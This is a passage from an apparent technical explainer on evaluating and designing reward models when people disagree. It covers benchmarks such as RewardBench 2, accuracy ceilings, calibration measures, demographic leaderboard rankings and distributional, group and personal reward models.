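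They had a reason to avoid ordinary preference data. Annotators disagree so often in older test sets, such as those from Anthropic's assistant and OpenAI's summarisation project, that accuracy tops out somewhere between 60% and 70%. RewardBench includes four older sets at half weight, and the results look like a ceiling. Five reward models with overall scores from 79 to 89 all averaged about 75% on the older sets. (The average can exceed 70% because it also covers two other sets.)

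*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder test than its predecessor. About 70% of its 1,865 prompts come from real conversations that earlier benchmarks had not used. Outside the Ties domain, each prompt has one correct response and three wrong ones, so random guessing is right 25% of the time, instead of 50% with two responses.

| Domain | Prompts | How the creators decided which response is correct |
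|---|---|---|
| Focus | 495 | Wrong responses answer a slightly altered version of the prompt |
| Factuality | 475 | Two language models judged accuracy separately and had to agree |
| Safety | 450 | GPT-4o applied written rules on when to comply, and people checked every example |
| Mathematics | 183 | A majority vote among model answers, followed by a manual check |
| Precise instructions | 160 | A program checked a constraint, such as avoiding the letter "u" |
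| Ties | 102 | The creators checked several correct answers and several wrong ones by hand |

Malik and colleagues chose tests of correctness because preferences are subjective. This makes sense for errors such as a wrong date or a bug, which a reward model shouldn't reward just because some annotators missed them. But a benchmark could also include the question about gold and silver gifts, with its 356-word and 53-word responses. On that question, it would only measure whether a reward model shares the benchmark creators' taste in length, whichever response they marked as correct.

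Safety falls somewhere in between. UltraRM scored the refusal higher in only 18% of RewardBench's pairs with dangerous requests and 21% of those with offensive ones, but it scored the answer higher in 95% of the pairs where RewardBench's creators wanted an answer. People disagree about when a chatbot should refuse, so they would not all count the same choices as errors. Malik and colleagues tried to avoid areas where users might disagree, which makes their labels easier to defend but means their test covers less of that disagreement.

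A high benchmark score predicts some kinds of usefulness. Malik and colleagues tested 113 reward models with best-of-N sampling, in which a language model writes several responses and the reward model picks one. The reward models' benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with their best-of-N performance on other tests, mostly of mathematics, coding, factual knowledge and following instructions. These tests also mostly have correct answers, so the correlation doesn't show that the reward models represent people's tastes.

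The link between benchmark scores and performance was weaker when the researchers used 17 reward models to train a policy with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. Reward models with scores from about 50 to 68 produced similarly good policies, and policy performance dropped sharply when the reward model and the policy came from different base models. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that, among top reward models, higher scores on the original RewardBench went with lower performance after RLHF. The paper also criticises RewardBench for lacking diverse human preferences, though this may not be the reason for the negative correlation.

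The Ties domain is the only part of RewardBench 2 that counts several answers as correct. For a prompt such as "Name a color of the rainbow", a reward model should score every correct answer above every wrong one, and the margin between correct and wrong answers should exceed the spread among the correct ones. Scores of 5 for red, 4 for green and 1 for brown meet both conditions. If green drops to 2, the order is still right, but the 3-point gap between red and green exceeds the 1-point gap between green and brown.

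The Ties domain tests indifference more than disagreement, since few people mind whether an answer names red or green. A high score on it doesn't guarantee small reward gaps elsewhere. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B scored 82% on Ties, but on MultiPref pairs that most annotators had called a tie, its scores gave the higher-rated response an average 76% chance of winning. Some later work leaves the domain out. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) asks AI judges to pick the best of four responses and drops the 102 Ties prompts because they don't fit that setup.

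### The accuracy ceiling

On questions of taste, even a perfect reward model can have a low accuracy. Suppose that people split 95 to 5 on half of a benchmark's pairs and 60 to 40 on the other half. A reward model that ignores who is asking does best by choosing the majority's favourite every time, and it then matches

0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 60% = 77.5%

of individual labels. To do better, it would need information about the person. If the benchmark instead uses the true majority's choice as the label, the same model scores 100%, and the 40% who disagree on half of the pairs disappear from the results.

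The majority label from a small panel can differ from the majority preference in the population. If the population splits 60–40, a majority of three randomly drawn annotators will pick the less popular response 35% of the time. Because of such errors, a perfect model would match only 82% of the majority labels in this benchmark, and its score would rise if the creators hired more annotators, even though the model had not changed.

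The ceiling also shrinks the score differences between models. A model that predicts the majority's choice on the clear pairs but picks at random on the other half would match 72.5% of individual labels, only five points below the best possible score. A developer could easily dismiss that gap.

Zhang and colleagues tested reward models against individual annotators' labels in MultiPref. Two large public models and two that they trained on the dataset each matched 64% to 66% of the labels. Some models reach 95% or more on parts of RewardBench, but the gap is hard to interpret without knowing the highest score that disagreement between annotators allows on MultiPref. The four models were quite different but scored about the same, which suggests that this maximum may be low, although they could also share the same weaknesses.

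### What a pooled score hides

A single average can also conceal that a reward model works much better for one group than another. If it agrees with 75% of the choices of a group that supplies 80% of the data, and with 55% of everyone else's, the pooled score is

0.8 × 75% + 0.2 × 55% = 71%

A model that agreed with both groups 71% of the time would get the same score. Suppose a new version agrees with the larger group 80% of the time and with the smaller group 50% of the time. The pooled score improves to 74%, even though the model does no better than chance for the smaller group.

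Reporting each group's score separately solves this, as long as the scores include confidence intervals. With 1,000 pairs in the same proportions, the 95% interval would run from 72% to 78% for the larger group and from 48% to 62% for the smaller one. With only 50 pairs from the smaller group, its interval would run from 41% to 69%. These figures assume that the labels are independent. If each person labelled many pairs, researchers should calculate the interval by resampling people instead of pairs, which usually makes it wider. As with agreement disparity, the gap is easiest to interpret when both groups judged the same pairs.

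### Scoring the split as well as the winner

Accuracy depends only on which response has the higher score. To test whether a reward model also recognises how divided people are, researchers can compare its predicted probability with the soft label. Let p be the share of people who choose A and q the model's prediction for that share. Two standard measures, averaged over individual votes, are

Brier score = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

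cross-entropy = −p · log q − (1 − p) · log(1 − q)

Lower is better for both measures, and both are lowest when q = p. Reward models already minimise cross-entropy in training. The table applies the measures to three invented reward models on the benchmark with 95–5 and 60–40 pairs. All three models choose the majority's favourite every time.

| Predicted share for the majority's choice | Accuracy on individual labels | Brier score | Cross-entropy |
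|---|---|---|---|
| 95% on clear pairs, 60% on split pairs | 77.5% | 0.144 | 0.44 |
| 77.5% on every pair | 77.5% | 0.174 | 0.53 |
| 95% on every pair | 77.5% | 0.205 | 0.71 |

Accuracy doesn't distinguish these models, though the other measures do. The overconfident model in the last row has a worse cross-entropy than a model that predicts 50% for every pair, which would score 0.69. Its Brier score is still better than the 0.25 that model would get, because the Brier score penalises confident mistakes less heavily than cross-entropy does.

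The term p(1 − p) in the Brier score comes from disagreement between people, so no model that ignores the user can remove it. Two randomly chosen annotators disagree on a pair with probability 2p(1 − p), so the lowest Brier score such a model can reach is half the disagreement rate. In the example, that rate is 28.75%, which gives the 0.144 in the first row. For annotators who agree 72.6% of the time, as OpenAI's did for InstructGPT, the limit would be about 0.137 if we ignore ties.

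Researchers need at least two annotators per pair to estimate this limit, and two are enough if there are many pairs. Measuring the split on a single pair takes far more annotators. With ten votes on a 60–40 pair, the standard error of the observed share is about 15 percentage points. Researchers can therefore use small panels to measure how well a reward model predicts disagreement overall, but not to identify which individual pairs it gets wrong.

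Both measures also require the reward gaps to be on the right scale. Some reward models don't use the Bradley-Terry formula, so their gaps don't translate directly into probabilities. A fair test would first find the multiplier that best fits each model's gaps to a separate set of votes.

Researchers need the same people to label the same comparisons more than once, because vote counts alone can't distinguish a firm minority from inconsistent annotators. If people answer against their own settled preferences a fifth of the time, even a model that predicts those preferences perfectly can match only 80% of their answers.

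### Tests for individual users

A benchmark can test whether a reward model can serve one person only if the right answer differs between users. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,830 questions about entertainment, lifestyle and society, each asked by a different user. The questions come from LaMP-QA, a dataset that also includes users' earlier questions and a list of points that each user wanted the answer to cover. For each question, Google's Gemini-3-Flash wrote one answer that covered these points and another that avoided them. The benchmark counts the first as correct.

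Five people rated all the answers from 1 to 5. For coverage of the user's points, the chosen answers averaged 4.8 to 4.9 across the three subject areas, and the rejected answers averaged 1.4 to 1.5. The rejected answers also scored 0.4 to 0.7 points lower on helpfulness and about 0.3 to 0.4 points lower on factual accuracy. Ma and colleagues conclude that the answers differ only in how well they suit the user, but a reward model could use the differences in helpfulness and accuracy to choose correctly without knowing anything about the user.

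Gemini-3-Flash had the highest score, 75.9% on lifestyle questions, and scored 75.5% on society and 72.4% on entertainment. Most other models scored between 60% and 72%. Ma and colleagues present this as evidence that reward models struggle with personalisation. However, the models did not receive the user's history in the main test, because standard reward models are not trained to use it. Without that history a model can't personalise its choice, so these scores mostly measure how often a user's preferences match those of people in general.

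When Gemini-3-Flash received the list of points, its accuracy rose to between 98% and 99%. The labels therefore follow the lists consistently, but the same model had used the same lists to write the answers. The benchmark doesn't show whether the users themselves would have preferred the chosen answers. Writing style also helps predict which answer was chosen, since simple classifiers that used only function words, or features such as sentence length and punctuation, picked it 61% to 65% of the time. Rewording the answers barely changed the accuracy of six reward models, so the models probably relied on more than surface style.

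Giving reward models a user's past questions directly made them less accurate. They did better when a separate model was trained to turn those questions into a list of points the user would probably want. With that list, accuracy recovered and was often higher than without any history. A benchmark for personalisation should therefore report scores with and without information about the user, since only the difference shows how much a model gained from it.

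Ma and colleagues also claim that their benchmark predicts how well a reward model will work in practice. They used six reward models to select responses from a small language model (best-of-N sampling) or to train it (PPO), and an AI judge checked whether the responses covered each user's points. Spearman's correlation between the benchmark ranking and the final ranking was 0.26 for best-of-N sampling and 0.37 for PPO. Two earlier personalised test sets had lower correlations, between 0.03 and 0.14.

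These correlations are weak evidence. With only six reward models, a random ordering would reach 0.37 or more about a quarter of the time. The reward model with the lowest average accuracy on the benchmark produced the second-best responses in both tests. A measure that gives more weight to the top of the ranking yields much higher scores (0.92 and 0.93 out of 1), mainly because the same reward model came first in every ranking. Ma and colleagues note that each accuracy figure is based on roughly a thousand pairs, but that doesn't make up for ranking only six models. The PPO runs also had no KL penalty, and two of the six policies ended up worse than the untrained model, so ordinary RLHF might produce a different order.

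### AI judges on pairs that divide people

Many evaluations replace human annotators with an AI judge, a language model that picks the better of two responses or declares a tie. Zhang and colleagues gave a judge the prompt from Arena-Hard, an automatic benchmark, and measured how often it picked a winner on MultiPref and HelpSteer2.

| Pairs | Winner picked on MultiPref | Winner picked on HelpSteer2 |
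|---|---|---|
| Agreed preferences | 73% | 65% |
| Agreed ties | 43% | 52% |
| All diverging preferences | 74% | 57% |
| Sharpest conflicts | 76% | 65% |

On MultiPref, the judge picked a clear winner as often when annotators chose opposite responses as when they agreed. On HelpSteer2, this was true only for the pairs where annotators disagreed most sharply. Across all diverging pairs, the judge picked a winner at a rate closer to its rate for ties. As in the test of reward gaps, only a few people rated each pair, so a clear winner may be the right verdict on some of the disputed pairs.

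Zhang and colleagues tested the judge on diverging pairs with prompts from Anthropic's harmlessness data. When one response complied with the request and the other refused, the judge favoured the complying one 68% of the time and the refusal 18% of the time. Among refusals, those that encouraged the user to seek professional help won 77% of comparisons with refusals that didn't, while those that plainly stated an inability to comply won only 22%.

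A model that follows a strict policy, such as refusing whenever some users would want it to, will therefore lose points on these prompts. Zhang and colleagues don't report how many annotators favoured each kind of response, so the figures don't show whether the judge disagrees with most people. If 68% of people also prefer the complying response, the judge agrees with the majority but still penalises a policy that the model's developer chose deliberately.

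Judges can similarly penalize clarifying questions. On ambiguous prompts, one judge gave an average of 8.5 out of 10 to responses that covered several interpretations and 6.9 to those that asked what the user meant. The judge saw only the first turn, but a clarifying question helps in the next one, when the model can give a better answer. A fair test would have to let the conversation continue, though some users would still prefer an immediate answer.

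To find prompts where this matters, Zhang and colleagues used a reward model that predicts the full spread of helpfulness ratings. For each response, they calculated

divisiveness = probability of a rating of 1 × probability of a rating of 5

and averaged it over the responses of five leading language models. They applied this to WildBench, a benchmark of real user prompts with an AI judge, and checked the 50 most divisive prompts by hand. In 21 of them, some models complied and others refused, and the judge always favoured the complying response. Another eight were ambiguous. In six of those, one of the models had asked a clarifying question, and that response lost five times.

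The researchers propose removing such prompts from general benchmarks. Their check shows that the method can find problem cases, but 29 of 50 is hard to judge without knowing how many such cases a random sample would contain. They also don't report how removing the prompts would change the ranking of models on WildBench.

### When to remove contested items

Removing contested prompts makes sense when a benchmark is meant to measure a skill. Suppose a benchmark has 90 coding prompts, on which two equally good models each win half, and ten prompts that only test whether a model is willing to answer. If the judge always favours compliance, the more willing model wins 55 to 45. A developer who wants to know which model writes better code should leave those ten out. It also makes sense to remove a prompt when the disagreement comes from faulty wording or a labelling error, because the votes then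 don't reflect what anyone wants.

Removing contested pairs is harder to justify when the benchmark is supposed to measure how well a model serves its users. If the larger of two groups prefers A on every pair and the smaller group prefers B on 10% of them, a model that always chooses A agrees with the smaller group 90% of the time. Removing the contested pairs raises that figure to 100%, although the model hasn't changed, and erases the only evidence that it fails the smaller group. Similarly, dropping the 60–40 pairs from the earlier example would raise the accuracy ceiling from 77.5% to 95%.

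Developers can move contested items into a separate set, keep every vote and report how each model handles those items. The remaining items would give a clean measure of skill, and developers could still see who disagrees with the model's choices.

### Model rankings in PRISM

Leaderboards rank language models by people's votes in live conversations, merging everyone's preferences into a single ranking. Kirk and colleagues used PRISM to see how much the ranking depends on who votes and what they talk about. They took 6,669 conversations from 1,246 participants, so that each person contributed equal numbers of unrestricted, value-related and controversial conversations. Their ranking method simulates a random walk among the 21 models, in which a step from one model to another is more likely if the second often beats the first. A model's score is the share of time the walk spends on it.

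The models' ranking changed with the participants' location. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among Americans than overall, the 7-billion-parameter Llama ranked seven places lower in Asia, and Mistral 7B ranked seven places higher in Africa. The ranking also changed with the subject. Zephyr 7B did well in controversial conversations but not in unrestricted ones, and the reverse was true of Claude 2.

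But samples of 100 people were so noisy that the top ten models had fairly similar chances of coming out ahead. At least one of PRISM's regional groups is smaller than that, and the shifts of seven places are the most extreme among many comparisons, so chance could explain much of them. Ranks are especially unstable when models are close. If k models are equally good and we rank them twice with independent samples, each model moves by an average of

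(k² − 1) / (3k)

places. For ten models, that is 3.3 places without any difference in taste.

PRISM's ranking also differs from Chatbot Arena's. OpenAI's GPT models did significantly worse in PRISM, and open models such as Zephyr did better. Kirk and colleagues suggest that this could be due to PRISM's more diverse participants, its emphasis on controversial subjects or its different incentives. Refusals lowered scores, so a model that tends to refuse sensitive requests would lose more points on controversial subjects than on coding questions. The comparison doesn't show how much of the difference comes from the people who voted.

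### Age, politics and ethnicity in HUMAINE

A much larger leaderboard, HUMAINE, can separate group differences from noise more reliably. For *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) recruited 23,404 people in the United States and the United Kingdom through Prolific, the company they work for. They set recruitment targets for 22 groups defined by country and by age, ethnicity or political affiliation. Each participant chose a subject and sent the same messages to two anonymous models at once. After at least three turns, participants picked a winner or a tie, both overall and on four specific qualities, such as communication style. The study covered 28 models.

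The researchers analysed the votes with an extension of the Bradley-Terry model that allows for ties:

P(A wins) = exp(η) / [exp(η) + exp(−η) + ν]

P(tie) = ν / [exp(η) + exp(−η) + ν]

Here η is A's advantage over B for a particular participant, and ν sets how common ties are. With ν = 0.22 and two equal models (η = 0), 10% of votes are ties and each model wins 45%. If η rises to 0.2, A wins 54% and B wins 36%.

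A participant's η combines the overall difference in skill between the two models with adjustments for the participant's age, ethnicity and politics. The method estimates all of the adjustments together, so it can separate the effect of age from those of ethnicity and politics. It pulls uncertain adjustments towards zero, which keeps a few unusual votes from producing a large estimated group difference. It then weights the results to match the census. Because the adjustments are added together, the method would miss a preference found only among, for example, young conservatives.

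Rankings varied most by age. On average, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for politics and 1.3 for ethnicity. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those aged 55 and over. In Britain, it ranked second in the younger group and tenth in the older one. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first among older participants in both countries and first overall, with a 95.6% probability of being the best of the 28 models.

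These shifts in rank between age groups can be consistent with the small age differences in the surveys discussed earlier. If the average win rates of 28 models were evenly spaced from 35% to 65%, neighbouring models would be 1.1 percentage points apart, so a change of about three points would move a model 2.8 places. Petrova and colleagues report that many of the lower-ranked models are statistically indistinguishable, so some of the movement among them may be noise. Differences in win rates between age groups would be easier to interpret than differences in rank.

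As in PRISM, age groups may have talked about different subjects. If Magistral Medium handles younger people's subjects better than older people's, its rank could fall with age even if everyone has the same taste. Petrova and colleagues also tested only three kinds of demographic difference, which did not include gender or education.

Participants aged 55 and over called a tie on the overall winner more often than those under 35 (12.5% compared with 9.7%). The tie rate varied much more by question than by age, with ties making up 10% of votes on the overall winner and 65% on trust, ethics and safety. The models may have been equally trustworthy, or the conversations may rarely have raised these issues, since most participants were looking for information. Petrova and colleagues recommend testing such qualities with conversations designed to bring them up. Without such tests, the high tie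 rate is poor evidence that people agree about what a safe response looks like.

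## Reward models that represent more than one preference

Researchers have tried three ways to avoid fitting a single score to everyone's preferences. The methods differ mainly in what the developer has to know about the annotators.

| Design | What training requires | What the model predicts for a response |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of rewards | Labels from many people, without their identities | An average reward and how widely people differ from it |
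| Rewards by group | Each annotator's group, or clusters found in the choices | One reward for each group |
| Rewards by person | A record of which choices came from the same person | One reward for each person |

A developer can tell from a predicted spread that people are likely to disagree about a response, but not which users would like it. Developers can use group or personal rewards to give different users different answers, but these rewards require more data about people.

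### Predicting how widely people differ

In distributional preference learning, Siththaranjan and colleagues account for hidden context by replacing the single reward with a bell curve. For each response, the model predicts an average μ and a variance, and the method treats an annotator's reward as a random draw from that curve. The chance that an annotator prefers A is then

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(var_A + var_B))

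where Φ(z) is the chance that a draw from a standard bell curve falls below z. The square root is the combined standard deviation of the two rewards. If A's average is 1 higher than B's and the combined deviation is 1, A wins 84% of the time. If the deviation is 4, A wins only 60% of the time.

Zhang and colleagues kept the bell curves but trained on more of what annotators had recorded. Their model converts the difference between two rewards into a label. A difference of less than 0.5 in either direction is a tie, 0.5 to 1.5 is a slight preference, and anything larger is a significant preference. Training matches the predicted share of each label to the annotators' labels. The model also assumes that a person's rewards for two responses rise and fall together when many annotators called the pair a tie, since people tend to judge similar responses alike.

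These cutoffs let the model distinguish indifference from conflict. Suppose two responses have the same average reward. With a combined deviation of 0.5, 68% of annotators would call a tie and almost nobody would have a significant preference. With a deviation of 2, only 20% would call a tie and 45% would have a significant preference, split evenly between the two responses. A Bradley-Terry model gives a reward gap of zero in both cases.

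To find pairs that divide people, Zhang and colleagues calculated

disagreement score = λ(σ_A + σ_B) − |μ_A − μ_B|

where σ is a response's predicted standard deviation and λ is a weight tuned on separate data. They measured the result by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Here it is the chance that a randomly chosen pair with a sharp conflict gets a higher disagreement score than a randomly chosen pair without one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. For the Bradley-Terry models, a smaller reward gap counts as a sign of disagreement.

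| Reward model | Accuracy, MultiPref | AUROC, MultiPref | Accuracy, HelpSteer2 | AUROC, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, merged labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Bradley-Terry, every label | 64.8% | 0.438 | 67.8% | 0.489 |
| Bell curves, original training method | 53.3% | 0.549 | 57.4% | 0.573 |
| Bell curves, Zhang and colleagues | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
| Probability of each rating from 1 to 5 | – | – | 65.9% | 0.648 |

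Zhang and colleagues report an improvement of 0.16 over standard reward models, from 0.458 to 0.615 on MultiPref. On HelpSteer2, their bell-curve model improved on the baseline by only 0.10, while a model that predicts the chance of each rating improved on it by about 0.16. The MultiPref improvement is also larger because the baseline, a Bradley-Terry model, did worse than guessing. It would have scored 0.54 if large reward gaps, rather than small ones, had counted as a sign of conflict.

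An AUROC of 0.615 is too low to identify individual conflicts reliably. Sharp conflicts make up 11% of MultiPref. A developer who flagged the 11% of pairs with the highest disagreement scores would find a sharp conflict in about one in five of them, compared with one in nine pairs chosen at random, and would miss about four fifths of the sharp conflicts. These estimates assume that the scores of pairs with and without a conflict follow bell curves of equal width. Even a very good model couldn't reach an AUROC of 1 on this test, because three to five labels per pair are a noisy record of who disagrees.

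### Why choices alone cannot fix the spread

If a dataset records only which response won, many different spreads fit it equally well. A gap of 1 with a combined deviation of 1 predicts that 84% of people choose A, and so does a gap of 2 with a deviation of 2, because

Φ(1/1) = Φ(2/2) = 84%

Multiplying every average and every standard deviation by the same number never changes a predicted choice. More annotators wouldn't help distinguish the two explanations, since both imply the same votes.

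Labels that record the strength of a preference can distinguish the two cases. With Zhang and colleagues' cutoff of 1.5, 31% of people would significantly prefer A in the first case and 60% in the second. The method works only if annotators mean roughly the same thing by "significantly better".

Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, solve the problem for data without such labels. They add a rough judgement of each response on its own, such as bad, normal or good. The boundaries between these categories are two fixed points on the reward scale, τ₁ and τ₂, which they call anchors. If q₁ and q₂ are the shares of people who place a response above each anchor, and z₁ and z₂ are the points where Φ equals those shares, then

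standard deviation = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂)

average = τ₁ + standard deviation × z₁

In an example with the anchors at 0 and 1, 84% of people rate a response at least normal and 50% rate it good. Then z₁ is 1 and z₂ is 0, so the average and the standard deviation are both 1. If 69% rate another response at least normal and 50% rate it good, z₁ is 0.5 and z₂ is still 0, so the average is still 1 but the standard deviation is 2.

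The proof assumes that the judgements come from the people whose preferences the model should represent. In the experiments, they came from an existing reward model, Skywork, or from two DeepSeek language models. Each response received one judgement, so any spread around it reflects how hard it is to predict that judgement from the text, which may have little to do with how much people disagree. The human votes still influence the predicted spread, but the model has to fit both kinds of data with the same two numbers.

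When Fang and colleagues trained models with 3 billion parameters on MultiPref, the versions with anchors scored between 78% and 82% on RewardBench, compared with 72% for a Bradley-Terry model trained on soft labels and 73% for a bell-curve model without anchors. Neither baseline received the judges' labels, so some of the gain may come from copying a stronger model's judgments. A fairer test would also train a Bradley-Terry model on those labels. On PPE-P, a benchmark based on human preferences, the version with labels from DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 58.2%, slightly below the Bradley-Terry model's 59.3%.

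In Zhang and colleagues' test, the original training method was barely more accurate than guessing on MultiPref. Fang and colleagues' bell-curve model without anchors uses the same formula with soft labels, and it was about as accurate as Bradley-Terry. The formula is therefore probably not the cause of the earlier result.

### What to do with a predicted spread

A developer can use the spread to avoid responses that many people might dislike. Instead of the average, the policy or a best-of-N selection can use a low quantile of the predicted reward:

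cautious reward = average + Φ⁻¹(q) × standard deviation

With q = 16%, this subtracts one standard deviation. Fang and colleagues found that using lower quantiles in best-of-N sampling selected responses that scored higher on another reward model, UltraRM. This doesn't show whether the selected responses suited more people.

Caution makes sense for jailbreak prompts, where annotators judging harmlessness strongly reject responses that look helpful. But it can remove responses that a minority values highly. For example, at the 16% quantile, a divisive response with an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 2 scores −1, while a bland one with an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5 scores 0, so everyone gets the bland response.

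A bell curve also has only one peak, so it represents two opposing groups poorly. A model that predicts the chance of each rating avoids this limit, which may be one reason it did best at finding conflicts on HelpSteer2. Neither version can match a response to the people who want it.

### Protecting the worst-off group

*MaxMin-RLHF*, whose impossibility result concerned a single reward, proposes a separate reward model for each group. The developer doesn't need to know the groups in advance. The algorithm assigns each annotator to the reward model that best predicts their choices, retrains each model on its assigned annotators, and repeats these steps. It then trains one policy to

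maximise [ smallest average reward in any group − β × KL divergence from the starting model ]

Suppose that a policy has to choose one of three responses, and that the two groups value them as follows:

| Response | Reward for the 80% group | Reward for the 20% group | Average across people | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| C | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

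Maximising the average gives A. The MaxMin rule gives C, which costs 0.1 on average and raises the smaller group from 0 to 0.7.

This comparison depends on where each group's scale begins. Predicted choices depend only on differences in reward, so adding 1 to all of the smaller group's rewards wouldn't change them. That group's rewards would be 1, 2 and 1.7. The lower of the two groups' rewards would be 1 for A and 0.7 for C, and the same rule would pick A. The developer has to set a common zero point, for example by giving the starting model's responses an average reward of zero in every group. This requires a judgement about who counts as badly off, which the developer can't derive from the preference data.

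The clusters may not correspond to any recognisable group. Wu and Bodhwani point out that a hidden component can predict comparisons well without representing a stable value or a community. They recommend checking whether it reappears when researchers resample the data, whether it predicts answers to new questions, and whether it adds anything to simpler descriptions of people. Without these checks, a method that prioritises the worst-off group could mistake a cluster of careless annotators for that group and let their answers determine the model's behaviour for everyone.

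The evidence for such methods is also limited. Zhang and colleagues note that *MaxMin-RLHF* and several other approaches relied on simulated disagreements, whose features and frequencies the researchers had chosen. The researchers therefore created the clear groups that appear in these tests.

### Equal scores for different groups' answers

FaRM, the method that Li and colleagues proposed after their audit, keeps a single reward model and tries to make it treat groups more equally. Language models first answer controversial questions as imagined members of different groups. Training then reduces

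(1 − λ) × average of (r(x, a₁) − r(x, a₂))² + λ × (change in the model's parameters)²

where a₁ and a₂ are answers written for two groups. The first part pushes their scores together, and the second keeps the model close to its original version. With λ = 0, a model could get a perfect result by giving every response the same score.

| Reward model | Average agreement disparity (points) | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
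|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, original | 5.9 | 94.4 | 40.8 | 49.9 | 76.4 |
| Gemma 2B, with FaRM | 3.4 | 88.8 | 37.8 | 45.4 | 71.1 |
| Llama 3B, original | 5.5 | 91.6 | 84.9 | 92.7 | 94.5 |
| Llama 3B, with FaRM | 3.1 | 81.8 | 73.9 | 87.5 | 86.1 |

The last four columns show accuracy on parts of RewardBench. FaRM cut the average disparity by more than 40%, but accuracy fell by up to 11 points. Li and colleagues report that agreement improved for groups the model had matched poorly but could fall slightly for groups it had matched well.

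FaRM may have narrowed the gaps between groups partly by making the reward model less accurate. A reward model that picks at random agrees with every group half the time, so it has no disparity except by chance. If FaRM had only reversed verdicts at random, it would have had to reverse about 6% to 16% of them to produce the accuracy losses on the Llama model. That would shrink the gaps by 12% to 32%, compared with the observed 44%, so random reversals don't seem to explain the whole effect. However, FaRM may have changed verdicts more often on PRISM's closely matched responses. The researchers also chose the best value of λ on the test data, which makes the results look somewhat better than they would on new data.

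FaRM also inherits the risk that the audit's imagined group members are stereotypes. Even with realistic answers, equal scores can be the wrong goal. A reward model should prefer a better argued or more accurate answer, whoever it was written for. And when two groups want different answers, scoring them equally doesn't help either group get the one it wants.

### Steering by country

*Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Oh, Deepak and colleagues, 2026) trained a separate reward model for each of seven countries: Australia, Canada, Chile, Israel, Mexico, New Zealand and South Africa. It used PRISM data and started from an existing "global" reward model, either a small one from OpenAssistant or the larger Tülu 3.

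Their method first filters out the pairs on which the global model already agrees with the country's annotators, because these should teach the new model little about the country. It then gives each remaining pair the weight

weight = min(exp((r_global(chosen) − r_global(rejected)) / β), 1)

With β = 1, a pair gets a weight of 0.82 if the global model scored the chosen response 0.2 lower than the rejected one, but only 0.05 if it scored the chosen response 3 lower. Oh and colleagues reason that mild disagreements reflect subtle cultural differences, while extreme ones are more likely to be errors or outliers. But the same rule would give almost no weight to a preference that most people in a country share if the global model scored the response they prefer far below the other one.

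The table shows accuracy averaged over the seven countries. "Contested pairs" are those on which the annotators disagreed with the global model.

| Training | OpenAssistant, all pairs | OpenAssistant, contested pairs | Tülu 3, all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global model, no country data | 58.6% | 0% | 62.6% |
| All of the country's pairs | 62.1% | 27.4% | 62.9% |
| Filtering only | 46.9% | 63.0% | 39.1% |
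| Weighting only | 61.1% | 18.2% | 63.0% |
| Filtering and weighting | 62.7% | 40.6% | 61.4% |
| Filtering and weighting, tuned | 63.4% | 28.7% | 61.8% |

Filtering alone did worse than chance overall. It leaves only pairs that the global model got wrong, so a new model trained on them most easily learns to reverse the global model's rankings. Weighting prevents this largely by keeping the new model close to the global one. With weighting alone, the OpenAssistant version agreed with the annotators on only 18% of contested pairs.

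The abstract reports gains of up to 7 points, which refers to Mexico with the OpenAssistant model, where accuracy rose from 60.9% with ordinary training to 67.7%. On Tülu 3, the best method beat ordinary training by 0.15 points on average. The researchers included countries with more than 20 participants and reserved 15% of each country's participants for testing, so a country with 30 participants would have only four or five people in the test set. A few unusual people could produce a difference of several points.

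It's also unclear how much of the gain is specific to a country. A model trained on Chilean data also learns features of PRISM that are shared across countries, such as its short replies and sensitive topics. To separate the two effects, researchers could test the Chilean model on Mexican annotators, or compare it with a model trained on pooled data from all seven countries. If the Chilean model predicted Chilean and Mexican annotators' preferences equally well, the gain would come from these shared features rather than from preferences specific to Chile.

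Oh and colleagues warn that national averages can hide minorities within a country and encourage cultural stereotypes. All of their training data is in English, so it is a poor basis for predicting what people in Chile want from a chatbot in Spanish. Background also predicts individual preferences only weakly, so knowing a user's country helps little in choosing an answer for that user.

### Shared features and personal weights

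A personal reward model avoids assumptions about groups by learning from someone's own choices. Training a separate network for each person would take far too much data, so most methods share nearly everything:

r_u(x, y) = w_u · φ(x, y)

The features φ(x, y) are a short list of numbers that describe a response, and all users share the network that produces them. The weights w_u show how much user u cares about each feature. The dot means multiplying each feature by its weight and adding the results. The chance that the user prefers A is then

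P(u prefers A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−w_u · (φ_A − φ_B)))

The same features can lead to opposite recommendations for users who weight them differently. Suppose the features are detail and warmth, and response A has 2 more units of detail and 1 less of warmth than response B. For a user who weights detail at 1 and warmth at 0.5, A's advantage is 2 − 0.5 = 1.5, so this user chooses A 82% of the time. For a user who weights them at 0.2 and 1.5, A's advantage is 0.4 − 1.5 = −1.1, so this user chooses A only 25% of the time.

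PAL, LoRe and models with learned "reward features" all use versions of this idea. As Oh and colleagues describe it, PAL represents each user as a weighted mixture of a few typical preference profiles, so it can adapt to a new user from a small number of choices. The set of weights for all users has low rank, so a few underlying dimensions generate everyone's preferences. If those dimensions leave something out, no choice of weights can add it. For example, a developer can't expect the model to learn a feature for faith-based comfort if annotators never saw responses that offered it.

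In a real model, the features are also unlabeled. Doubling a feature and halving everyone's weight for it leaves every reward unchanged, and so do many ways of mixing features if the weights are adjusted to match. A feature that looks like "warmth" may partly measure length or politeness. Researchers can trust the predictions without knowing what a weight means, but they should be careful about describing a person by their weights.

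### How little one person's choices reveal

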